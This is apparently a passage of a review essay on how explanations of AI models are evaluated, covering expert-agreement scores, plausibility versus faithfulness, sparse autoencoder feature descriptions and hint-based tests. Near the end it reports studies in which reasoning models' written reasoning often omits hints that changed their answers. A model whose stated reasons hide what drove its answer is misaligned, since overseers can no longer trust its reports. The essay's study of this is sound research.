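The criteria may explain much of it. One criterion for emotion is whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant, and almost any remark about tone satisfies it. The sepsis criteria contain thresholds and combinations, so a claim can be true and relevant and still earn only half a point. Jin and colleagues warn that FIXScores are not comparable between tasks because each task has its own formula. The same caution seems to apply to T-FIX, where each task has its own list of criteria.

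Explanations often scored highly even when the model's answer was wrong. GPT-5-mini's explanations of astronomical objects averaged 0.89, yet it classified only 19% of the objects correctly, so most of those explanations argued for the wrong conclusion in terms that astronomers approve of. This can happen because many of the criteria describe what to look at, such as how fast an object brightens and fades, and a model can discuss that for any object. In one case, the evaluator gave full marks to the claim that a decline at all wavelengths supported a particular type of supernova. An astrophysicist who reviewed the scores objected that short-lived astronomical events generally decline that way.

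Havaldar and colleagues conclude that T-FIXScores and accuracy are largely independent, because most of the correlations they computed for each task and type of prompt were weak or statistically insignificant. With 100 examples, however, their test had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so it may have missed modest correlations. The cardiac task may also be poorly suited to finding a correlation, because its criteria describe signs of an approaching cardiac arrest, while its "correct" answers record whether at least three vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen level, soon went out of range.

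Chapagai and colleagues found something similar for heatmaps. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest region and checked whether this separated a network's correct findings from its false alarms. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the score was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. At two hospitals in Vietnam, it rose to 0.62 for the first network, but the network's own confidence scored 0.69, so a doctor would have gained little or nothing by trusting the more anatomically sensible heatmaps.

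### Checking the criteria and the scores

Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) helped build the criteria for the seven tasks. OpenAI's o3, a language model, first searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. The experts then removed, added and reworded items, leaving about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

That figure could mean that the drafts were good, or that busy people tend to accept a reasonable-looking list and that omissions are harder to notice than errors. A second group of experts who wrote their own lists without seeing the draft would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Havaldar and colleagues make expert review of the drafted criteria optional in their instructions for extending T-FIX to a new field. Anyone who skipped it would be measuring agreement with a language model's reading of the literature.

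One of the sepsis criteria shows how much the wording of a list can matter. It gives credit for mentioning antibiotics or blood cultures in the first two hours, because they indicate that a clinician suspects a serious infection. This is clinically sound, but if a model had merely learned to detect clinicians' suspicion, as the Epic Sepsis Model largely had, its explanations could get full credit for mentioning them. The criterion is also partly circular in this dataset, where a patient counts as high-risk only if someone drew a blood culture or gave antibiotics for at least two hours.

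To check the evaluator, six people graded its decisions on 35 explanations, five per task, giving half credit for partly correct decisions. The average score was 94% for splitting explanations into claims, 87% for filtering and grouping, and 92% for the final labels. The graders were machine learning PhD students who were trained by the experts and were among the paper's authors. Two people graded each example, and their agreement on the last two steps was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For sepsis it was 0.35. The 92% is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate if trained graders often disagree about whether a label is right.

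The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, though Havaldar and colleagues do not report how often. In medicine, agreement was high only after the researchers revised the prompts in response to the experts' comments. These reviews therefore partly served to tune the system, which makes them weaker evidence that it works on new explanations. A cardiologist noticed that the system had treated 30 as an advanced age. The sepsis reviewer pointed out that risk factors are not diagnostic criteria, and that doctors reason more flexibly than fixed scoring rules allow.

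Scores also depend on which language model does the evaluating, a general problem with using these models as judges. Havaldar and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with two other evaluators and describe the rankings as largely consistent. But for surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations came last of the six with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, second with a Gemini model and first with Qwen2.5-VL, so the choice of evaluator could change which model a developer picks for surgeons.

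None of the four stages queries the model whose explanation is being scored. The evaluator receives only the patient's record, the prediction and the explanation, so it would give the same score if a medical student had written the explanation afterwards to justify the prediction. Havaldar and colleagues worry that explanations that conflict with expert reasoning may rest on spurious features, but a low score doesn't show whether the model used such features or described sound reasoning badly.

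T-FIX leaves to future work the question of how explanations that agree with experts affect practitioners' decisions. It therefore provides no evidence that a doctor who reads an explanation scoring 0.9 will treat a patient better than one who reads an explanation scoring 0.4.

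## Does agreement with experts show that an explanation is faithful?

An agreement score compares an explanation with a record of what experts believe, and the model enters the comparison only through the explanation. If *f* is the model, *g* the explanation method and *h* the experts' annotations or criteria for an input *x*, then

*agreement = similarity(g(f, x), h(x))*

An explanation of a sepsis alert may score high on agreement with experts because the model is sound and the explanation describes it correctly, or because the explanation method shows experts what they expect. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) describes this as an entanglement of the model with the explanation method. It compares the method to a telescope, which has no influence on what is in the sky.

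Agreement with experts is weaker evidence of faithfulness when unfaithful explanations also agree often. Suppose that half of all explanation methods are faithful and that 80% of models rely on the features experts would choose. A faithful method then agrees with experts 80% of the time. If unfaithful methods agree 20% of the time, by luck, an explanation that agrees has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of being faithful. If unfaithful methods always agree, because their developers tuned them to please experts, the chance is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) = 44%, lower than the 50% chance before checking agreement.

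The same calculation depends on how many models reason as experts would. In its catalogue of evaluation measures, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, identifies the central assumption that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended rationale. This assumption can fail, as it did for the network that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre of its images. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues from a causal diagram that, for a given explanation, plausibility and faithfulness are independent. This holds only if nothing else connects the model with human knowledge, but something usually does, because many models learn from labels that people supply. Agreement with experts can therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness, provided nobody selected the explanation method for that agreement.

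### The four combinations

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that a faithful explanation can completely fail a test of agreement. They trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits by multiplying pixels by weights and summing the products. These products are the model's whole calculation, so a heatmap of them is faithful by construction. The heatmaps scored 100% in the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's highest point falls inside a box around the digit. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that the top left pixel always contributed most. This raised the model's scores for all ten digits equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell to 0%.

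The two versions of this model supply the top row of the table:

| | Agrees with people's annotations | Disagrees with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Heatmap of the original digit model, which peaks on the digit | Heatmap of the altered model, which peaks in the corner |
| **Unfaithful** | Outlines of the objects in a photograph, drawn by an edge detector that never uses the model | Random importance scores |

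The altered model is a slightly awkward example because its corner pixel cannot affect which digit the model predicts, and XAI-Units treated giving credit to such an input as a mistake. The heatmap correctly describes how the model computed the score for "7", but it does not explain why 7 scored higher than 1.

A second experiment, by Wang and Wang, avoids that difficulty. They altered photographs, by amounts too small to see, until an untrained network classified 99.96% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% of the originals. Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked much worse for this network than for a trained one. The untrained network had never learned what any object looks like, so a heatmap that neatly picked out the object might well have been unfaithful. But Wang and Wang did not separately test whether the untidy heatmaps were faithful.

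The edge detector is the most troubling of the four cases because some real explanation methods resemble it. Nauta and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' demonstration that heatmaps can look very similar to an edge detector's output, and a warning that viewers may then take the edges as the reason for the prediction. Wang and Wang say in their summary that unfaithful explanations score low whenever the model is sensible. Their edge detector is a counterexample, because it would outline the same objects for any model. So even someone who knows that a model is sensible cannot infer from a high score that the explanation is faithful.

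### A useful feature that has nothing to do with the outcome

Experts may also reject a faithful explanation of a model that has no faults. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age is a suppressor variable here, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

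Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. Let z be the outcome and d a disturbance unrelated to it:

*x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d*

The best model is *f = x₁ − x₂*, which equals z and is always right. A model using x₁ alone would make errors because of d, and one using x₂ alone would do no better than chance.

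Suppose z = 2 and d = 3, so that x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3 and the output is 2. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives the attribution (5, −3). This attribution is faithful because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 5 and setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 3. An expert who knows which measurements bear on the disease would approve only of x₁, which receives 5/(5 + 3) = 62.5% of the faithful attribution when signs are ignored.

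The attribution (2, 0) puts all its weight on x₁ and adds up to the correct output, but it wrongly implies that the model would give the same answer without x₂. A developer who chose between the two attributions by expert agreement would choose this one.

The expert is also right, because "important" can mean two things. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes them: a feature can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to the outcome. x₂ is important only in the first sense. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adopts the second sense and treats credit for a suppressor as an error. So does a method called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In this example it gives all the credit to x₁, which is correct as a statement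 about which feature varies with the outcome.

Most popular methods give some credit to suppressors. Wilming and colleagues worked through a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best weights satisfy

*w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂*

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the unrelated feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to such unrelated features. For SHAP, this may depend on how the software handles missing features.

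Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot use these methods in any straightforward way to judge whether a model is sound. They also criticise removal tests, which give a method a better score for highlighting x₂ because the model does worse without it. That objection is less convincing if the test is meant only to establish what the model computes, since the model does rely on x₂. But their example of a hiring model shows why a faithful list of features may not be enough for an auditor. The model might give weight to an applicant's sex only to cancel its effect on another feature, such as a test score that favours men. If d in the two-feature example is the effect of sex, the output x₁ − x₂ is unrelated to sex. An auditor who saw "sex" on the list and had it deleted would introduce bias, because the model would be left with x₁ = z + d.

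### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule contradicts medical knowledge, but it reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

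The rule was part of the model, so it was a faithful explanation, and it was valuable because it contradicted what doctors knew. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the alternatives. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have corrected that, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight.

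Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, so doctors can inspect every part. It was the most accurate of the models they compared on this dataset, and it had learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lowered the risk. The earlier project had missed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well.

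An agreement score that accounted for the direction of each effect would have penalised the asthma rule. A score based on overlap might not have, because asthma is a disease of the airways and doctors would expect to find it on a list of features that matter in pneumonia. An explanation that marked asthma as important without showing the direction of its effect would have looked plausible and hidden the danger.

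Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who get the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

### What the gene models had learned

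Agreement with experts can make a model of biology look more knowledgeable than it is. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity in roughly 30 million cells. It used sparse autoencoders, as InterPLM did for proteins, to extract 82,525 internal features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT.

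To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and looked for unusually large overlaps with known sets of genes in five databases. One of them, TRRUST, lists the genes that are controlled by each transcription factor, a protein that turns other genes up or down. In Geneformer, 43,241 features (52.4%) matched at least one database, and in scGPT 31.0% did.

Kendiukhov then tested whether these labels described what the features do in the model. The first test switched off 50 well-labelled Geneformer features, one at a time, and compared the effect on genes that fitted the label with the effect on all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the ratio was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features, so many labels did correspond to an influence on the model's output. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, meaning that the effect on labelled genes was about the same as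 on other genes. However, Kendiukhov had to enter the same placeholder value for every gene in the scGPT test, so its result is weak evidence.

In the second test, Kendiukhov checked whether Geneformer represents which genes control which. The data came from experiments with CRISPRi, a technique that suppresses a chosen gene in living cells. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which one of 100 genes had been suppressed, with 20 cells for each gene. Of these genes, 48 code for transcription factors listed in TRRUST. If the model represented regulation, suppressing one of these 48 genes should change features associated with the genes it controls.

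Suppressing a gene changed at least one of Geneformer's features in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. The labelling procedure had found 112 matches between features and transcription factors' target lists in the same layer, so anyone judging the model by its labels would have expected a much better result.

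The problem might have been the autoencoders, which Kendiukhov had trained on a single type of cell. Training new ones on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells raised the count to 5 of 48. But none of the original three was among the five, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in the model itself, which has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. Kendiukhov reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of the same models' attention weights.

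That conclusion is plausible but not certain. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the real relationships, and an average of only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, so there was little to match against its lists. A helpful control would run the same comparison on the genes whose measured activity changed in the cells. If those rarely matched TRRUST either, the poor match would more likely be due to the database or the small number of cells than to the model. Kendiukhov also ran this test only on Geneformer. Whatever the cause, the 52.4% doesn't show whether the model has learned how genes regulate each other.

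### Should plausibility be a criterion at all?

Despite these problems, plausibility is a very common standard. Of the 181 papers in the survey by Nauta and colleagues that evaluated explanations quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites these figures and a study in which 8 of 25 machine learning practitioners chose an explanation method by its plausibility. The paper recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods.

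Its main argument distinguishes two ways developers use agreement scores. The first is to keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its explanations match the annotations. This can produce a better model, one that relies on the features people consider relevant, but it doesn't improve the explanation method. The second is to keep the model fixed and look for the method whose explanations match best. The model then makes the same mistakes as before, but the explanations of those mistakes become more convincing. Earlier work by the same researchers, on two medical imaging tasks, found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. Similarly, in the T-FIX results for astronomical objects, high scores accompanied mostly wrong answers.

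The argument is persuasive for anyone choosing a method, even if all the candidates are reasonably faithful. Its strength depends on how users' trust changes when they read convincing explanations of wrong answers, which experiments would need to measure.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* makes plausibility a precondition for intelligibility because people rely on it to make sense of things. Critics of the plausibility criterion give the counterexample of a model that recognises a bee in a picture by the flower it is on. A heatmap that highlights the flower is implausible and hard to interpret. Adding a sentence that says the model recognised the bee by the flower makes the explanation easy to understand, though the flower is still a bad reason. This seems to refute the strict claim that only plausible explanations are intelligible. It is compatible with the milder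 view of Dembinsky and colleagues, who include plausibility among the properties of a good explanation because it helps people accept and interpret one.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) interviewed six members of nursing staff and six AI experts for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They argue that people who have to act on a recommendation often need to know why it makes sense rather than how the algorithm produced it, so plausibility in context should sometimes come before algorithmic detail. A medical argument for a dose may well help a nurse more than a list of SHAP values. But experts who endorse that argument are agreeing with the dose, which does not show that the argument describes how the model chose it. Meske and colleagues present such explanations as a complement to the usual kind, and accept that someone still has to ensure they are faithful.

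### Using disagreement to find faults

If an explanation is known to be faithful, its disagreement with experts is evidence about the model. Wang and Wang argue that a mismatch with prior knowledge should count against the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches. The asthma rule is the obvious example of this approach succeeding. It succeeded because the model was its own explanation, so the pattern could not be an artifact of a separate explanation method.

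Methods that explain a separate model have a weaker record. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* suggests judging them by whether plausibility falls when something is wrong. For 16 methods applied to a model that grades brain tumours from MRI scans, the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The paper also summarises two studies that used known shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested were only sometimes reliable at revealing shortcuts in five image tasks. Sun and colleagues found that two of six methods were highly sensitive to a misleading signal in chest X-rays. Such sensitivity is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, because heatmaps in the watermark experiment highlighted the mark even in networks that had never learned to rely on it.

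Suppressors further complicate the search for faults because, like shortcuts, they make a faithful explanation look wrong. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the suspicious feature is associated with the outcome in the data. In the two-feature example, the suppressor x₂ has no association with z, while an order for a blood culture is strongly associated with sepsis, and asthma was associated with survival. The check cannot show whether an association will hold where the hospital plans to use the model. That requires someone who knows how the data arose, such as the doctors who knew that asthma patients went straight to intensive care.

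### Incomplete knowledge and rival explanations

Experts are sometimes wrong. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model may use complex patterns that nobody has yet discovered. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the original numbers, its score fell by about 0.01. The drop is small, but it suggests that the experts' ranges left out useful information.

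The curve the model learned for age also contains details that no textbook would predict, including small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. They are less sure about the jump at 86, which might come from doctors treating very old patients differently or might be an artefact. A score based on medical knowledge would count both jumps as errors, even though one may be a real effect that experts did not know about.

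Databases of expert knowledge have gaps too, as Swiss-Prot did for the Nudix box. Kendiukhov checked four layers of Geneformer and found that, in each, at least 95% of the features that matched no database belonged to groups that also contained matched features. This is poor evidence that the unmatched features represent real biology, because each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, which together cover almost every feature.

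Explanations can also change experts' beliefs. Haufe and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly see a suppressor highlighted may come to believe that it carries information about the outcome. If those people later annotated data for a benchmark, explanations that repeated the mistake would score higher.

Even complete and correct expert knowledge may support more than one explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that tells zebras from salmon. The model could use anatomy, since zebras have stripes and salmon have gills, or habitat, since zebras live in savannas and salmon in rivers. An annotator who marks only the animal will give a low score to a faithful explanation of a model that uses habitat.

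A model can also have several valid explanations. Wang and Wang note that a linear model's weights and the products of its weights and inputs are both legitimate attributions, since the weights show how sensitive the output is to each feature and the products show how much each feature contributed. For the model x₁ − x₂, the weights (1, −1) put 50% of the attribution on the feature that experts approve of, while the products put 62.5% there. For another patient with the same outcome, z = 2, and d = −3, the products are (−1, 3) and the share falls to 25%. The model is right about both patients, and all three attributions are faithful.

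## How are explanations of language models scored without people?

T-FIX compares a language model's explanation with experts' criteria, without running the model again. Other tests run the model to check the predictions that an explanation implies about the model's behaviour. These tests apply to short descriptions of the features inside a network and to the reasons a model gives for its own answers.

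### What an internal feature is

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, the activation, and updates that list layer by layer. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock:

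*x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ*

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learns, and each z is the strength of that direction in x. An internal feature is a direction together with its strength, and it is active when z is above zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) split activations from the model Gemma-2-2B, each a list of 2,304 numbers, into 73,728 features, of which roughly 80 to 320 are active at a time.

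In the standard version, training minimises

*(squared distance between x and the sum) + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)*

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand, so researchers have to check for that afterwards.

### Scoring a description by prediction

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used procedure. A language model reads 40 short passages in which a feature was active, with the responsible tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. One feature responded to phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

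A second language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

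Suppose a feature is active in passages about septic shock. The test has 10 passages in which it was active and 10 random others, one of which is about flu. Two imperfect descriptions might do as follows:

| Description | Active passages picked | Other passages picked | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Illness" | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "Septic shock in newborns" | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

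The broad description scores much higher, but it would be almost useless on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant passages. If 10% of all passages concern illness, a million passages include about 100,000 that fit the description and at most 100 in which the feature is active, so precision falls from 0.91 to about 0.001. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticizes this kind of scoring for depending too heavily on recall, which lets broad descriptions score well even when they are inaccurate. Adding more near misses to the test, such as passages about flu and pneumonia, would expose the error.

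The scores can still show large differences. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used 10 passages where the neuron was active and 10 where it was silent for each of 100 neurons, and reports an average accuracy of 0.866 for a network designed to be readable and 0.565 for a conventional one. Broad descriptions could have inflated both figures, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A description of when a feature is active can also miss how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features, they propose strengthening the feature while the model writes, then measuring how much easier it becomes to guess the description from the resulting text.

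### Networks that have learned nothing

Randomising a network's weights showed that some heatmaps did not depend on what the network had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same test to description scores. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Both were well above the near-chance scores of a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower and the gap between trained and random was wider.

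A random network still receives the words of the text as input, and some of its features responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks". A description that names the word is correct and should score high, but the score doesn't show that the network had learned anything.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas, while features in the random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. InterPLM's matches with biological concepts passed a similar control.

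Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each direction started at random, and training had to keep its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. They conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

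However, the restriction is looser than it sounds. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

*d = 0.8r + 0.6u*

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these features had plenty of room to learn. A harsher version fixed the encoder, the part that determines which features are active, at random values. Only about 30% of its features then scored above 0.7. Description scores therefore do respond to severe damage, though they barely register a moderate handicap.

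### How steady the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard benchmark's description score five times on one autoencoder. The results were consistent, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, but Chanin could not check whether they were correct. Unlike some of the benchmark's other scores, the description score could not be compared with the truth on synthetic activations, because synthetic features have no text to describe.

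The scores of individual features are much less steady. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features using different example passages from the same collection of texts. Differences between features that persisted across draws accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores in one language model and 7% in another. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the next about as much as expected by chance.

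These findings are compatible because random errors mostly cancel in an average. If each feature's score is off by about 0.1 at random, the average over 1,000 features is off by about 0.003. The errors don't cancel for an auditor who relies on one feature, so the auditor should score it on several draws before trusting its description.

Comparing scores between papers is risky, even when the scores are averages. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the texts, the draw, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. Some of the effect of the texts may reflect real differences in how features behave, since a feature for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two similar collections of general web text.

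### Features that miss what they seem to detect

A feature described as "harmful requests" might respond to only some harmful requests. The usual test is poorly suited to finding this out, because its active passages are ones to which the feature did respond, and its random passages seldom contain a harmful request. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for it directly. A language model reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes 10 new ones like them:

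*sensitivity = (new passages that activate the feature) / (all new passages)*

The language model isn't given a description, so a bad description cannot lower the result. Sensitivity is roughly the precision a perfect description would have on closely related texts, where the usual test has the fewest examples.

Most features responded to most of the new passages. But of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor examples, Tian and colleagues mixed some that had failed to activate a feature with real examples and had annotators judge them without knowing which was which. The annotators rated 79% of these new passages and 83% of the real examples as indistinguishable from the feature's other examples.

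Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity is known to suffer when a general feature such as "maths" fails to activate because a specific one such as "algebra" is already active, which can happen because training favours using few features at once. The averages cover only some of each autoencoder's features. In the largest autoencoders, Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of features because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages, so the sensitivity of most features in those autoencoders is unknown.

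### Do good descriptions predict practical success?

Engineers can steer a language model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, for example to make it write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared their description scores with their steering scores. For the steering scores, a language model rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

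Across autoencoders, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between description scores and steering performance was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better description score in a random pair also steered better about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues chose the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved, but its correlation with description scores fell to about zero. Measurement error may hide part of the relationship, since each concept's final steering score came from only five instructions. Even so, a developer who wants to steer a model should test steering directly.

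Practical tests also have weaknesses. Korznikov and colleagues tried to change one fact that a model associates with a city, such as its country, while leaving others intact. Their restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Chanin found that an autoencoder's scores on two other practical tests in the benchmark could fall as it trained longer. Chanin also cites studies in which simpler methods beat autoencoders at practical tasks, including one in which prompting steered models better.

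### Reasons a model gives for its own answers

A language model can also explain an answer in words, but its stated reason may not match what produced the answer. The intervention test checks one possible influence at a time. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether a patient has sepsis, and the model answers no. The researcher adds the sentence "The registrar suspects sepsis" and asks again. If the answer changes to yes and the stated reason cites only lactate and heart rate, the explanation omits something that changed the answer. If the answer changes and the reason mentions the registrar, the explanation passes. If the answer stays the same, the researcher learns little about that sentence.

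Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures may not describe current models.

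Chance can distort such a rate, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. Suppose a hint towards B changes 30 answers to B, but repeating the questions without the hint changes 6, so the hint caused about 24 of the 30 changes. If 8 of the stated reasons mention the hint, the rate is about 8/24, or 33%, rather than 8/30, or 27%.

An explanation can pass this test and still be misleading or incomplete. It may present the registrar's opinion as a minor point when that opinion decided the answer, or omit other influences that nobody tested. A model might also mention every hint it is given, including those that did not affect its answer. Measuring how often its explanations cite such hints would help to detect this.

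Stated reasons can be informative despite these failures. In the *Pando* experiments, true reasons improved predictions of a model's answers more than any tool that analyzed the network's internals. But the researchers had trained those models to state true reasons, and users cannot assume that an ordinary model does so.

### Objections to the usual tests

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are poorly suited to the reasons language models give for their own answers. They object to measuring plausibility by similarity to a single human explanation, because people often explain the same decision differently. Annotators judging whether a post is hate speech, for example, may disagree about the label as well as the reasons. A layperson may also accept technical language in which a doctor would spot an error.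 They recommend collecting judgments from people with the relevant expertise, accepting several valid explanations, and having domain experts validate the measure.

Scoring a model against several accepted explanations requires a rule for combining the scores. Suppose one doctor cites lactate and blood pressure, another cites temperature and heart rate, and the model's explanation uses the second pair. Its overlap is 0 with the first doctor and 1 with the second. Averaging gives 0.5, which penalises the model for a disagreement between doctors. Taking the best match gives 1, but high scores become easier to get with each added doctor, so scores are comparable only when the number of doctors is the same.

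Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise tests that alter the input, because a model's answers vary from run to run and can change even when a comma is removed. They recommend measuring sensitivity to wording separately and not treating a single run as definitive. For the sepsis question, a researcher could ask each version many times and include a control that adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

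They also object that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still assign a sentiment to a review after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed. This objection is weaker because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if a stated reason cites those words and the answer stays the same without them, that can be evidence that the reason was unfaithful. The evidence is not conclusive, since the words may have been sufficient for the answer without being necessary, just as one abnormal reading is sufficient but not necessary to trigger an alarm that sounds when either of two readings is abnormal.

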